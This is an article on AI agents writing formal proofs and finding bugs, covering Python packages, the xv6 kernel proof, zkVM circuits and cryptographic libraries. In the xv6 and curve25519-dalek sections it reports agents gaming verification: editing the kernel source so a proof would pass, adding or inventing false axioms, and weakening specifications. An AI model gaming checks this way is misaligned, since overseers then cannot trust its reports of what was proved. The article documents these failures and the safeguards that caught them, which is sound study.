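A library can satisfy its no-crash theorem and still return nonsense. In Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, an AI agent found several such bugs in popular Python packages:

- NumPy, the standard package for numerical work, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These should always be positive, but rounding errors sometimes made them negative.
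- A function in an Amazon toolkit was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks. It returned the first chunk every time.
- Another Amazon tool computed a short code, or hash, to tell items apart. Every list got the same one.

None of these functions crashed. A fuzz test that only calls them would pass, and so would a proof based on that test.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. In software testing, an oracle is a way to recognize that something has gone wrong. A crash is a general-purpose oracle because it means failure in almost any program. Logic bugs rarely cause crashes, and each program has its own rules.

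The researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, first on known bugs and then on current software. The simplest methods worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they found new flaws in macOS, in Caliptra (an open design for a security component inside chips), in the Rust compiler, and in eBPF, the part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel. The Python interpreter's proof assumes, among other things, that the Rust compiler is correct.

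No-crash theorems also rule out failed assertions, so they can be extended to cover some logic bugs. If a programmer asserts that every Wald sample is positive, or that the chunks of a dictionary together make up the original, the same method would have to prove that the assertion always holds. The agent built by Maaz and colleagues writes such conditions. It reads a function's name, documentation and uses, proposes a property that should hold, and tests it on many generated inputs.

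Choosing the right property is hard for people too. Maaz and colleagues give the example of a sorting test that checks only whether the output is in order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

The agent also often reported bugs that weren't there. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, it produced 984 reports on more than 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be real bugs. When Claude ranked the reports, 86% of those at the top were real. Newer models presumably do better, but a mistaken property does more harm in verification than in testing. A programmer can dismiss a false bug report in a few minutes, whereas an agent trying to prove the same property might change correct code to satisfy it.

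One report concerned a function in the dateutil package that calculates the date of Easter. The agent found that it sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, which looks like a mistake. The package's maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because it can give dates in the older Julian calendar, and the days of the week don't line up with the modern one.

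## The xv6 operating system kernel, proved at machine-code level

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and shares it among all other programs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof for xv6, a small kernel that manages files and processes on several processor cores at once. Like Claude's no-crash proofs, the proof is about compiled machine code.

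People, including Kaashoek, wrote xv6, and they did not design it with verification in mind. According to MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*, it dates from 2006 and was inspired by an early version of Unix. AI agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the proofs and wrote out the specifications. The two researchers chose the method and the main theorem, and they were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Rocq checked the proofs.

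### The "echo hello world" theorem

A user controls xv6 by typing commands on a text console. At startup, the kernel runs a program called `init`, which starts the shell that reads these commands. The command `echo` prints whatever follows it.

The main theorem concerns the record of everything the user types and the system prints, along with each time the power goes on or off. If the user types `echo hello world`, the only reply the system can give is `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. These examples are adapted from the paper:

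| The user types | The console shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `echo hello world` | `hello world` | Permitted |
| `echo foo` | `exec echo failed` | Permitted, as a listed error |
| `echo foo` | `bar` | Forbidden |
| Nothing yet | `init: bogus message` | Forbidden |
| `seccomp xx` | Anything until the power next goes off | Permitted |
| `echo xx > /sh` | Anything, even after a restart | Unspecified |

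The command `seccomp xx` runs an unverified program in a sandbox that stops it from opening or deleting files. The program can still write to the console and could even print a fake shell prompt, so the theorem allows any output until the next restart. The last command in the table overwrites the shell with the text "xx". After that, the theorem no longer restricts console output, but it still guarantees that the kernel remains intact.

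The theorem also covers files, pipes (which pass one program's output to another) and a few more commands, including `cat` and `grep`. For example, if the user saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for the letter "a", the correct output is `again`.

The theorem is about a few words on a screen, but it covers a lot of code. To print `hello world`, the kernel must find the right program on the disk, load it, give it memory that no other program can change, and deliver its output. A bug in any of these steps that could put the wrong text on the console would make the theorem false.

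### A model of the whole computer

The proof needs a mathematical description of the machine. For the processor, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model, written in the Sail language. The model breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching the instruction, translating memory addresses and checking for interrupts, which are signals that a device or timer needs attention. They added models of shared memory, a disk, serial ports and the controller that delivers interrupts. They also modelled power cuts, which can come between any two steps and erase the memory but not the disk.

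The memory model is complicated because a real core's writes do not reach the other cores immediately. The model represents memory as an ordered list of all writes. A core sees its own writes, but it may read other data as they stood at an earlier point in the list. Suppose one core fills in a table and then sets a flag to 1. A second core could read the new flag value and still read the old table, unless its code has a "fence" instruction between the two reads to bring its view of memory up to date.

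The theorem applies to the compiled kernel, which has 8,725 instructions, and to the exact bytes on the initial disk. The proof doesn't assume the compiler is correct, but it has to cover whatever the compiler did. For example, xv6 divides a number by 360, the size in bytes of its record for a process. The compiler replaced this with a division by 8 and a multiplication by a 19-digit constant, which stands in for dividing by 45. This works because the machine's numbers wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, and 45 times the constant wraps around to 1.

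The same trick is easier to follow with numbers that wrap round at 256, where multiplying by 171 divides by 3. This works because 3 × 171 = 513, which wraps round to 1. For example, 12 × 171 = 2,052, which wraps round to 4. The method gives the right answer only for exact multiples of 3, so the xv6 proof has to show that the number is always a multiple of 360.

### Dividing the machine among the proofs

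Concurrency makes a kernel much harder to verify than a program that does one thing at a time. Suppose two cores each increment a shared counter by reading its value, adding one and writing the result back. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and the kernel loses one of the additions. Checking every order of events is impractical, since two cores with only 20 steps each can interleave them in about 138 billion ways.

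Separation logic avoids this by giving each proof ownership of part of the machine's state. The statement

count ↦ 5

means that the counter holds 5 and also that no other thread may read or change it. The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate parts of the state, so two threads can never own the same location.

Something that several cores share, such as the counter, needs a lock. This is a memory location that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has taken it. Its invariant is

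lock ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1)

where ∨ means "or" and P is ownership of the counter, whatever its value. In words, a free lock owns the counter, and a taken lock does not. The proof for adding one then follows a single core:

1. The core swaps a 1 into the lock. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, so it tries again. If the old value was 0, the proof takes ownership of the counter out of the invariant.
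2. The core reads the counter, adds one and writes it back. No other core can interfere, because this proof owns the counter.
3. The proof returns ownership to the invariant, and the core sets the lock to 0.

Rocq also checked a general theorem that if every part of the system follows these rules, the result holds for every interleaving. The disk follows them too. While it copies data into memory, its part of the proof owns that memory, and ownership returns to the kernel when the copy is complete.

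The kernel must also keep working correctly when it runs programs that nobody has verified. The proof therefore considers every instruction such a program could run with ordinary privileges. The program owns only its own memory, so it can only continue or pass control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. During this part of the proof, the researchers unexpectedly found an instruction that lets an ordinary program put a core to sleep. It is harmless because the kernel's timer wakes the core again, but they had to change the invariant to allow it.

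### Size and cost

The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about a fifth of the Rocq, including the processor model and a copy of the compiled kernel, and agents wrote the rest. Around 725,000 lines of Rocq are about the kernel itself. This is 109 lines for each line of kernel source, compared with 23 for seL4, and 83 lines per instruction, compared with 33 in Claude's no-crash proofs, which establish much less.

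The work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The surviving records, which lack about 9% of the sessions, contain 6,058 prompts from the researchers. Half had 13 words or fewer, such as "finish the consoleintr proof". In the long ones, the researchers mostly told an agent which abstraction to use. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented several large computers.

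Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on the project every day, they spent less than seven person-months on it, whereas seL4's proof took about 20 person-years. Some of the difference is because they had verified file systems before and could build on an official processor model and on Iris, an established framework for separation logic. The seL4 team had to develop many of its own tools and methods.

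The two proofs also cover different things:

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | One | Eight |
| Interrupts inside the kernel | Mostly checked for at a few chosen points | Possible at almost any instruction |
| Start-up code | Outside the original proof | Covered |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Excluded | Part of the model |
| Every kernel call finishes | Proved | Not proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved, except for timing | Not proved |

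seL4's proof has also reached machine code. According to *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), RISC-V was the first 64-bit processor design for which this was done. xv6's proof goes further into the hardware, while seL4's establishes more about what the kernel guarantees to its users.

Other teams had made kernels easier to verify by simplifying them. In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues based their kernel's interface on xv6 but changed it to avoid unbounded loops, so that a solver could do most of the proving. CertiKOS, a hand-verified kernel, runs on several cores with many locks, but its model leaves out some of the hardware activity that xv6's proof includes. The agents verifying xv6 could handle enough detail that the researchers rarely had to change the code to suit the proof.

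For example, xv6 stops with an error if it tries to use a memory address that is already in use. A malicious program file seemed able to trigger this error by asking for an enormous amount of memory. The proof showed that it could not, because the machine would run out of physical memory before the kernel reached the error.

Maintaining the proofs also took little effort. Any change to xv6 moves instructions to new addresses and breaks proofs throughout the project. The researchers adopted new versions of the code 26 times, and the median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. Most updates were mechanical. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new code contained an extra check and the specification also had to change. That update was closer to the kind of change that took the seL4 team a person-year, although theirs was more far-reaching.

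Savings on this scale have also been reported for a compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude produced a 7,800-line proof for the CertiRocq compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken its author several months to write by hand.

### Thirteen bugs

The project exposed ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one in its `grep` program, one in the official processor model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean.

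| Where | Bug | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Processor model | A core could update a memory-mapping entry without checking that it was still valid | A mapping that another core had deleted came back |
| Translation into Lean | For "A and B", the model ran B even if A was false | The processor model behaved wrongly |
| Files | The kernel released a deleted file's number too early | A later file was left stranded on the disk until a restart |
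| Files | Programs could create files in deleted folders, or look for such a folder's deleted parent | The kernel stopped with an error |
| Files | The count of a file's names could overflow | Deleting a name stopped the kernel |
| Files | The kernel did not log a write that failed halfway | The file showed the new data at first and the old data later |
| Scheduler | The kernel switched interrupts back on too early | A core went to sleep although a process was ready to run |
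| Running programs | The kernel did not clear old instructions from the processor's cache | A new program ran pieces of an earlier one |
| Processes | The kernel changed the record of a process's parent without the right lock | Another core used the record at the same time |
| Processes | A request to kill process 0 marked an unused slot | A future process died as soon as it started |
| Console | Kernel messages and program output did not share a lock | The output queue overflowed |
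| Start-up | The kernel did not switch on a memory-management setting | On standard hardware, the kernel received signals that it could not handle |
| `grep` | The program mistook a line of 1,023 or more bytes for the end of the input | The search ended early without a warning |

Ownership made some of these bugs easy to see. The proof for ending a process got stuck because it had to change the record of the process's parent, but a different lock owned that record. In the console bug, the two ways of sending output each had a valid proof. The conflict appeared only when the researchers combined the proofs, because both claimed ownership of the same output queue.

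The start-up bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. The developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, which turns the missing setting on by default. The official model starts with it off, as the RISC-V standard requires.

The bug with deleted files depends on timing. When one process deletes a file, the kernel marks the file's number as free before it has finished the deletion, and for a moment it holds no lock. If a second process creates a file in that moment, the new file can get the same number. If the second process then deletes the new file, neither process cleans up. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were not sure that their fix was safe, since it worked differently from the rest of the file system. They added it to the official version of xv6 after the proof succeeded.

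### What the agents could and could not do

Agents usually finished detailed proofs with little help once a function had a clear specification and each piece of shared data had a clear owner. They were also good at repairing proofs after code changes and at making proofs faster to check. After the Rocq proof was complete, an agent translated the whole project into Lean with much less supervision than the original had needed. The Lean version was half as long, and the work exposed the bug in the translation tool.

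The agents were bad at choosing abstractions. For the file system, they specified the individual bytes in disk blocks, and the specifications grew so long that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them describe the disk as files and folders. The agents also had trouble with concurrency, especially with deciding which part of the system should own which data, and people had to do much of that work.

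An agent that had the wrong approach usually kept adding lemmas and special cases, sometimes for days, without getting closer to a proof. One agent, asked to show that the kernel is safe from any user program, began to list all the instructions and memory contents that a program might have. The researchers usually discarded such work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three rounds of this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich accept some of the blame, since in each case they had not fully understood the problem when they set the task.

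Reviews by other agents sometimes helped. One agent spent about two days revising its plan for the part of the kernel that keeps disk data in memory. Two other agents then reviewed the plan, and the three exchanged about ten versions in a few hours. Each round revealed problems that none of them had noticed. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

A more worrying failure came in the proof for creating a file. The kernel picks an unused file number, and the proof must show that no other process can interfere before the new file is ready. The bug with deleted files meant that another process could interfere, but the agent did not notice the bug. In one attempt, it changed xv6's source code so that the proof would go through. The researchers caught this because the agent had no permission to change the official copy. In another, it added an axiom, which an automatic report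 on the axioms behind the main theorem revealed.

Both safeguards worked, and both were outside the agent's control. Rocq alone would have accepted either proof, since one was valid for the changed code and the other was valid given the extra axiom. The researchers also learned to keep each function's specification and proof in separate files, because agents sometimes weakened the specification to make the proof easier when the two shared a file.

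Another problem, which the researchers nearly missed, was in the project's theorem that the file system survives a power cut. The theorem assumed that after every restart the disk held its original contents rather than whatever was on it when the power failed, so it guaranteed nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded this in a design document, but as one point in a long list of minor details, and the researchers had not read the whole document. They found out late in the work, when they asked an agent to confirm that everything was complete and to archive the finished plans, and it replied that this part was not complete.

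### Mistakes below the main theorem

The specifications of xv6's functions run to 85,000 lines, more than anyone would want to check by hand. Kaashoek and Zeldovich argue that people do not need to check most of them. The console theorem does not mention these intermediate specifications, which matter only as steps in its proof. If one is wrong in a way that the proof depends on, Rocq will reject the proof.

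The lock shows why this works, because three possible mistakes in its specification would each block the final proof. Suppose an agent writes a specification for taking the lock that never gives the caller ownership of the counter. The lock code may satisfy it, but the proof for adding one to the counter will fail because it needs that ownership. If the specification instead guarantees more than the lock code provides, the proof of the lock code will fail. An agent could also write a precondition that nothing can satisfy, such as owning the counter twice. The proof of the lock code would be trivial, but no caller's proof could use the specification.

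The console bug supports the argument, since two specifications that worked separately were incompatible when combined. Such mistakes still take time to fix, as each revision took about an hour while the researchers were strengthening the specifications for the `echo` theorem.

The argument applies only to behaviour that the main theorem restricts. The bug with process 0 broke none of the kernel's internal rules. The researchers found it because the specification describing the code's actual behaviour looked strange. None of the commands in the theorem's examples depends on killing process 0, so the theorem would probably have held with the bug still there. The specification for printing the kernel's debugging messages requires only that some text appear, so a message with the wrong number would pass.

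The permitted errors leave a larger gap. The theorem allows `exec echo failed` because the kernel may run out of memory. But the theorem covers only console output, which doesn't show how much memory was left, so it has to allow this message every time. A kernel that could never start `echo` would satisfy it, and so would a kernel that printed nothing at all. The researchers answer the second point well, though with a test rather than a proof, by running xv6 in QEMU, where it prints `hello world`.

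The main theorem also has to be right. The faulty crash theorem had a valid proof, but it described a machine that does not exist. The present console theorem would have exposed that mistake, because it requires a file saved before a restart to still be there afterwards. A stronger theorem therefore helps to check the model as well as the code.

People still have to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which take up 4,627 lines, excluding the 21,212 lines of the official processor model. Of the 4,627 lines, 1,591 describe what the console may show. Most of the rest describe the machine and could be reused in proofs about other software. This is much easier to read than 1.6 million lines, but it is still about 70% of the length of xv6's source code. Agents also wrote the 4,627 lines, and a mistake in them would not necessarily make a proof fail.

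### Progress, secrecy and the hardware model

The theorem does not guarantee progress, so a kernel that hangs does not violate it. The specifications require the code to take locks in a consistent order, which should in practice prevent the most common kind of deadlock, in which two cores wait for each other forever. But this is not part of the final theorem. xv6 still stops deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as space in its table of files in use. A program that opened enough files could presumably trigger this.

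Secrecy between processes is also unproved, so one process might be able to learn something about another's data. The kernel does protect its own memory from user programs, and a program in the sandbox cannot change files unless it starts with access to them.

The proof also depends on the model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 short tests to compare their model with QEMU, a real RISC-V board and a simulation of another processor, and found 35 differences. Many were minor, but one required them to correct the model and revise the proof of the disk driver, because the model handled disk requests strictly in order while QEMU sometimes reordered them.

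A proof can miss a bug if the model leaves out the hardware behaviour that triggers it. The version of the project published in September did not yet model an instruction cache that can hold outdated code, so a proof could have succeeded even though xv6 failed to clear the cache. The researchers added this behaviour later, and their tests confirmed that the real board keeps running old instructions until it receives the command to clear them.

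The official model still differs from QEMU because it describes one particular design for the table in which a processor stores recent address translations, and QEMU behaves differently. The RISC-V standard also lets processors reorder memory operations more freely than the researchers' model does. The theorem does not apply to chips that do this extra reordering, for example by letting other cores see two writes in the opposite order.

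## Cryptographic code: proved components and the bugs beside them

The xv6 proof does not show whether one process can learn another's secrets, which matters little in a kernel built for teaching. Cryptographic code has to protect secrets, so a proof that it won't crash covers only a small part of what its users need. The code must also follow its standard exactly, reject every forgery, and reveal no secrets through its running time. Proofs now cover some of these properties, but bugs have been found in code next to the proved parts.

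This pattern is older than AI-written proofs. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues reported bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that people had formally verified. The bugs were in the assumptions and tools around the proofs.

### How a zero-knowledge virtual machine can prove a false result

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program produced a certain output from a certain input. Others can check this proof instead of running the program again, which is useful for blockchains such as Ethereum. To make the proof, the zkVM records the run in tables of numbers, where a row might describe one instruction. Equations called constraints determine which rows are acceptable, and the constraints for one kind of operation form a circuit. The machine's operator fills in the tables, so only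 the constraints prevent cheating. If a constraint is missing, a row with a wrong result can pass, and a dishonest operator can prove a computation that never happened.

Suppose a circuit should add two numbers from 0 to 255 and wrap round at 256. It can require

c = a + b − 256k

with c between 0 and 255, and k either 0 or 1. For 200 + 100, the only solution is c = 44 and k = 1. Now leave out the condition on k. Circuits calculate with remainders modulo a large prime, where division by 256 always has an answer, so some k satisfies the equation for any c. The operator could claim that 200 + 100 = 7. Ordinary tests would not reveal the omission, because the zkVM's own software fills in the correct row.

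A zkVM's circuit is sound if nobody can prove a false claim about a program run. A gap in its soundness lets someone forge cryptographic proofs of such claims. Circuit soundness differs from the soundness of a proof checker such as Lean, where a bug could undermine a theorem about the circuit itself. A zkVM can also be incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove an honest run.

In June 2026, the Zcash cryptocurrency project disclosed a missing constraint in a circuit meant to stop people from spending the same private coin twice. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) reports that the bug could have allowed unlimited counterfeiting and had survived four years of testing and audits. A security researcher found it using one of Anthropic's models.

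### OpenVM: a correct processor and a faulty library

OpenVM is a zkVM based on the RISC-V processor design. In *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (February 2026), Sun announced that the firm Nethermind had helped prove in Lean that OpenVM's circuits for all 45 basic instructions match the official RISC-V model. The work found no circuit bugs. Sun does not mention any use of AI in it.

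The tables in a zkVM exchange messages over a shared channel called a bus, and every posted message must be matched. For example, a row that stores a value in memory posts a message, and a row that loads the value must take an identical one. Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* explains the proof method mainly through a later project, the zkVM Pico. The proof treats the messages from one row as a list of effects on the machine, such as "write 12 to register 3", and shows that the official instruction has the same effects. It then uses the fact that messages match to prove that memory is consistent, so that a load returns the value last stored.

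The critical flaw was in a companion library, `openvm-pairing`. zkao, zkSecurity's AI auditor, scanned OpenVM for more than nine and a half hours and reported the flaw among many other findings. People at zkSecurity then confirmed that an attacker could exploit it, according to *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026). General-purpose models with simpler set-ups had scanned the same code earlier and rated several findings critical or high severity, but none of those were exploitable.

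Pairings are operations on elliptic curves, and many digital signatures are valid only if a product of pairings equals 1. To check this with less computation, the library accepted a hint from the operator. Division illustrates how such a hint works and how it can go wrong. To divide 17 by 5, a program can accept a quotient q and a remainder r as a hint, both non-negative whole numbers, and check that 5q + r = 17 and r < 5. Only q = 3 and r = 2 pass both checks. Without the second check, q = 2 and r = 7 would also pass.

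OpenVM's library omitted a check of this kind. The theorem behind its shortcut requires one of the numbers to belong to a restricted set, but the library did not confirm that it did. A dishonest operator could therefore make any pairing equation appear true and pass off a forged signature as valid.

The Lean theorems were still true because they cover the processor's instructions, not the library, which is part of the guest program (the code that runs on the zkVM). A processor can correctly execute every instruction of a check that is itself inadequate. OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) lists the flaw in versions before 1.6.0, including the one that Axiom, Sun's company, promoted alongside the Lean proof.

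To catch the flaw, a theorem about the library would have to cover dishonest hints too:

∀ inputs, ∀ hint, check(inputs, hint) = true → the product of pairings is 1

A theorem that covered only honest hints could hold even for the faulty library. The words "for every hint" make this a security property because they include any hint an attacker might supply.

By August, Axiom had extended the proofs to OpenVM's circuits for two families of hash functions, Keccak and SHA-2. This time an AI agent wrote the proofs. People audited the specifications against the published standards, a program extracted the constraints from the production code, and Lean's comparator tool confirmed that the agent had proved the intended statements. The theorems rule out missing constraints in those circuits but do not cover guest libraries such as `openvm-pairing`.

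### SP1 Hypercube: a bug inside a circuit with a theorem

Unlike the OpenVM bug, which was outside the code that the proof concerned, the bug in SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM from Succinct, was in a circuit that had its own theorem. In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that Lean proofs covered all 62 core instructions. Nethermind had handled the proofs for arithmetic and logic instructions, and Succinct had handled those for jumps and memory. The announcement does not mention AI.

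In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team, Gunton (2026) examined what the theorems establish. Each establishes circuit soundness for a single step, which means roughly that if a row satisfies the constraints and matches the machine's state before an instruction, then the state after the instruction is the one RISC-V prescribes. Proving something about a whole program also requires that the bus works and memory is consistent, which Succinct listed as assumptions or future work.

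The bug concerned JALR, an instruction that adds an offset to a register and jumps to the resulting address. RISC-V sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero before the jump, so if the sum is 1,001, the program jumps to address 1,000. SP1 skipped this step and then required the address to be a multiple of 4. Since 1,001 is not a multiple of 4, no row for this jump satisfies the constraints. In testing, SP1 crashed while trying to prove a run that included such a jump.

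The bug was a failure of completeness. An attacker might have used it to halt a service, but could not have used it to prove a false result. Gunton thinks its practical effect may be limited, since compilers almost never produce such jumps.

The proof missed the bug for two reasons. The theorem assumes that the row satisfies the constraints, so it is automatically true for any input that the constraints reject. A circuit that rejected every row would satisfy all such theorems. The JALR theorem also assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4 before the lowest bit was cleared, which excludes the inputs that fail. A comment in the code described this assumption as provable in a newer version of SP1.

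SP1 passed 62 of 64 official RISC-V conformance tests, failing on JALR and on an instruction it had never implemented. Succinct fixed JALR in the next release.

Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V standard. The audit found more gaps, this time in the proofs:

| Instructions | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems in the rest |
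|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | JALR's theorem excluded valid inputs; two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six load theorems had unfinished proofs; one load had no theorem |
| Total | 62 | 51 | |

The contradictory assumptions came from a copying mistake. They required the same table entry to be both 0 and 1, so the theorem was vacuous. Four of the six load theorems also used the wrong specification, comparing 16-bit or 32-bit loads with an 8-bit load. These were faults in the verification, and Gunton reports no circuit bugs behind them. The vacuous theorem was easy to prove once corrected.

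Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system, because it is hard to work out what many small ones prove together. As in the xv6 proof, such theorems would also expose mistakes like the 8-bit loads. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a later SP1 project that models how a complete guest program runs.

### Assembly written together with its proof

The OpenVM flaw was in guest code. A zkSecurity experiment builds such code together with its proofs. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a programmer describes using agents in Claude Code to write RISC-V assembly for parts of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which executes Ethereum's contracts, and to prove it correct in Lean. The agents produce 200 to 600 changes a day, which the programmer often reviews and accepts on a phone.

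One of the programs adds two 256-bit numbers. It needs 30 instructions because the processor handles only 64 bits at a time and has to carry from one part to the next. It detects a carry by checking whether the result is smaller than one of the numbers added. With two decimal digits, for example, 75 + 48 leaves 23, which is smaller than 48, so there must have been a carry. According to the specification, if a and b are in memory before the code runs, a + b replaces b afterwards, and the pointer to the top of the stack moves by 32 bytes. The proof that the code meets this specification takes 20 lines.

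The project uses no compiler because CompCert's output would be too slow for this purpose and Rust does not yet have a complete definition of what its programs mean. The programmer also argues that agents can reason more easily about assembly they wrote than about a compiler's optimized output. The theorem still assumes that the machine follows RISC-V. A zkVM with a fault like SP1's might be unable to prove a run of a correct program.

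Reservoir's *evm.asm* calls the project an early experiment. Its goal is a theorem that covers everything from an Ethereum block's bytes to the resulting state. The agents have been developing a sophisticated division algorithm, but the programmer expects to drop it once zkVMs can supply hints. The proof would then have to cover dishonest hints, as would a proof of OpenVM's pairing library.

### SymCrypt and other production libraries

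Microsoft still uses the compiler and verifies code that its engineers write. It is writing new algorithms in Rust for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean. Aeneas also translated the AEGIS benchmark programs, and the verified proof checker con-ron uses it too. In the translation, a Rust function that changes an array in place becomes a Lean function that takes the old array and returns a new one. This works because Rust strictly limits which parts of a program can change the same data, so the proof can avoid much of the reasoning about memory that C requires.

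Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that AI agents help translate the published standards into Lean and help write and repair the proofs. Each Lean specification follows its standard closely, so people can compare the two line by line. It also runs as a program, so they can test it on official examples.

One theorem concerns the number-theoretic transform, a step in ML-KEM that works on 256 numbers representing a polynomial. ML-KEM is a method of agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. According to the theorem, if the input array represents a valid polynomial, the Rust function finishes without an error and its output represents the transform defined in the standard.

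In July 2026, Microsoft released complete proofs for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in test versions of Windows. Lean's June talk quoted Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Users still have to trust Aeneas, the Rust compiler and small hand-reviewed models of special processor instructions. An automatically generated web page lists the assumptions behind each theorem, so engineers can spot a wrong assumption without reading Lean. Such a page might have drawn attention to the JALR assumption.

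AI can also verify a library that has already been written. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used Claude to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library in the Signal messenger, with Verus. People supplied specifications for the public functions and a set of trusted facts with 48 axioms. Claude wrote the intermediate specifications and all the proofs connecting the public specifications to those facts in 11.4 hours, for $467. Verification by the library's own developers had taken three people five months, but the figures are not directly comparable because Claude started with much of the groundwork in place.

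An early version of that system reported 97.1% of the work as proved. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, and 10 of those axioms were false. Under one of them, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the rule. With a fresh context, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

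A proof without invented axioms can also miss a security bug. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote security software and its proofs in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The verifier proved all 49,280 verification conditions. Yet in a prototype of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two of the inputs the program uses to derive its keys. When the prototype connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message failed. The proofs missed the bug because no specification covered the order of the inputs.

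### Secrecy and running time

The correctness theorems for SymCrypt and the other libraries compare a single run with a specification. Secrecy requires a comparison of two runs. Suppose a function checks a guess against a secret PIN and stops at the first wrong digit. Its answer is always right, but it takes longer to reject a guess with three correct digits than a guess with none, which is a timing leak. A safer version always compares every digit. Both versions return the same answers, so a specification of the answers cannot tell them apart. The property that does is

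trace(p, s₁) = trace(p, s₂)

for every public input p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂. The trace records the steps that can affect timing. Programmers call code with this property "constant-time", although the time may still depend on public data.

mlkem-native, a production open-source implementation of ML-KEM, has constant-time proofs for its x86 and Arm assembly, checked by the proof assistant HOL Light. Each theorem states that the program's trace, which lists branches, memory accesses and variable-time instructions such as division, depends only on a list of public values. If that list includes a secret by mistake, the theorem doesn't rule out leaking it. The model also leaves out power consumption and speculative execution, in which a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether it will need them. The project has no such proof for its C code. Because a compiler can introduce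 leaks into constant-time code, the project tests the C code with many compilers.

The project's documentation does not credit AI with these proofs, and none of the AI-assisted projects in this section reports a proof of constant running time. Philipp checked it with two testing tools, Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude it, and the SymCrypt theorems Microsoft describes concern the code's results rather than its timing. Apple published proofs for its own ML-KEM code in May 2026, also without mentioning AI, and used testing and simulation to look for leaks. These projects therefore provide no solid evidence that AI can prove this property for production code. Such a proof is probably feasible, because agents already prove theorems about assembly and mlkem-native shows how to state this one.

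AI has achieved more on another kind of secrecy, the security of a cryptographic design. Such a proof typically compares two imaginary games. In one, an attacker sees real encrypted messages, and in the other, random data. If the attacker can barely tell them apart, the encryption reveals almost nothing. The proof gets from one game to the other through a series of small changes and adds up the attacker's chances of noticing them:

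|P₀ − Pₙ| ≤ |P₀ − P₁| + |P₁ − P₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ|

Here Pᵢ is the probability that the attacker answers "real" in game i.

*ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this work. A person writes down the design, the security definition and the main theorem. AI agents then choose the intermediate games and write the proofs, which the proof assistant EasyCrypt checks. The system took about five hours for ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used encryption method. The researchers estimate that the original proof took experts a few months.

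In *CatCrypt*, Spitters (2026) used generative AI to produce security theorems in Lean for 172 cryptographic constructions in two months. For 110 of them, a translation also connects the theorem to reference code in Rust. Because AI helped develop the library, Spitters planned to spend the following months auditing it for mistakes in the specifications.

A security proof for a cryptographic design does not automatically apply to code that implements it. Ma and colleagues proved the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305 as a design, and Sun and colleagues proved that a Rust version of ChaCha20, its encryption component, follows the published standard. The two proofs use separate formal descriptions in different tools, so a mismatch between the descriptions could go unnoticed. The attacker in a standard encryption security game also sees only messages, not the program's running time. *Formalization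 of security* (2026) describes an earlier project that used the CompCert compiler to carry a security proof for the encryption scheme RSA-OAEP down to assembly.

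## Who writes the specification, and how it goes wrong

The cryptographic projects worked from published standards, so engineers who doubted a specification could check it against the standard. Most programs have no such document, so someone has to work out what the program should do and express it in a formal language. Increasingly, the AI that writes the code and the proof does this too.

### Why a checker can't compare a theorem with a wish

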